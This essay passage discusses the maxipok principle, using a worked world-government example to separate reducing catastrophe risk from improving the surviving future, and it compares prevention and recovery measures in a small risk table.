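Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally OK. That does little harm if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or almost worthless, an assumption that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. The article rejects it, and separates two ways in which an action can improve the long-term future. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and count a catastrophe as 0. With subscript *b* for doing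 nothing and *x* for the action, the improvement is

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first part is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving future better.

The article's example is a decision about whether to create a strong world government. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the new government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. But it would also be more authoritarian and allow less diversity, which would lower the value of civilization by 5 per cent at every future time. If the future without it is worth 100, the result is

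$$(1 - 0.99) \times 100 + 1 \times (95 - 100) = 1 - 5 = -4$$

Following maxipok would mean creating the government, even though it makes the future worse on balance. The government would be worth creating only if the risk of extinction without it were more than 5 per cent.

Defenders of Dichotomy might say that any reasonably good civilization will eventually discover what is valuable and move towards it. The article replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is valuable and not care, or could avoid learning it. It adds that different groups may divide the future's resources, which would produce an outcome between the extremes. Others say that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects, but laws and values that people lock in this century could last as well.

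The argument against maxipok as a strict rule is convincing. It is harder to apply in practice, because people can agree on whether a policy reduces the risk of extinction long before they agree on whether it makes civilization 5 per cent worse forever. The article's suggestions partly avoid this difficulty. For example, governments could write treaties on space or the rights of digital minds that expire unless a later generation renews them. People can support an expiry clause without knowing which treaty is best.

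The example also shows a gap in the classification. A permanent 5 per cent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's thresholds of 50 or 90 per cent, and it need not involve any deaths. An assessor who looked only for catastrophic and existential risks would miss it, even though it could matter more than many recoverable disasters.

### Measures that reduce both risks

Governments rarely have to choose strictly between the two programmes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that monitoring, containment and fallback systems can help both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. For example, a water company whose staff can work without AI is harder to disable and can be restored sooner.

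The table applies several measures to the example from the start of the section.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% |
| Prevent half of all catastrophes, recoverable or not | 5% | 2% |
| Halve the chance of no recovery | 10% | 2% |
| Do both of these | 5% | 1.5% |
| Halve the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe | 10% | 2.5% |

Preventing catastrophes and improving recovery reduce existential risk by the same amount here, but prevention also spares the victims of disasters that humanity would have survived. If the two cost the same, people who care about the far future and people who care only about the present can both support prevention. Doing both removes 1.5 points of risk rather than 2, because better recovery reduces risk by less when catastrophes are rarer.

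Measures that help with one risk don't always help with the other. A shelter stocked for 10,000 people might prevent extinction but would save almost none of a pandemic's victims. Better compensation for people injured by AI systems would help the victims of small accidents but do little to prevent extinction. Neither prevention nor recovery, as the table defines them, affects the 1 per cent chance that people lose power without a catastrophe. To reduce that chance, governments would have to make sure people could still run essential services and overrule AI systems, even in years when nothing had gone wrong.
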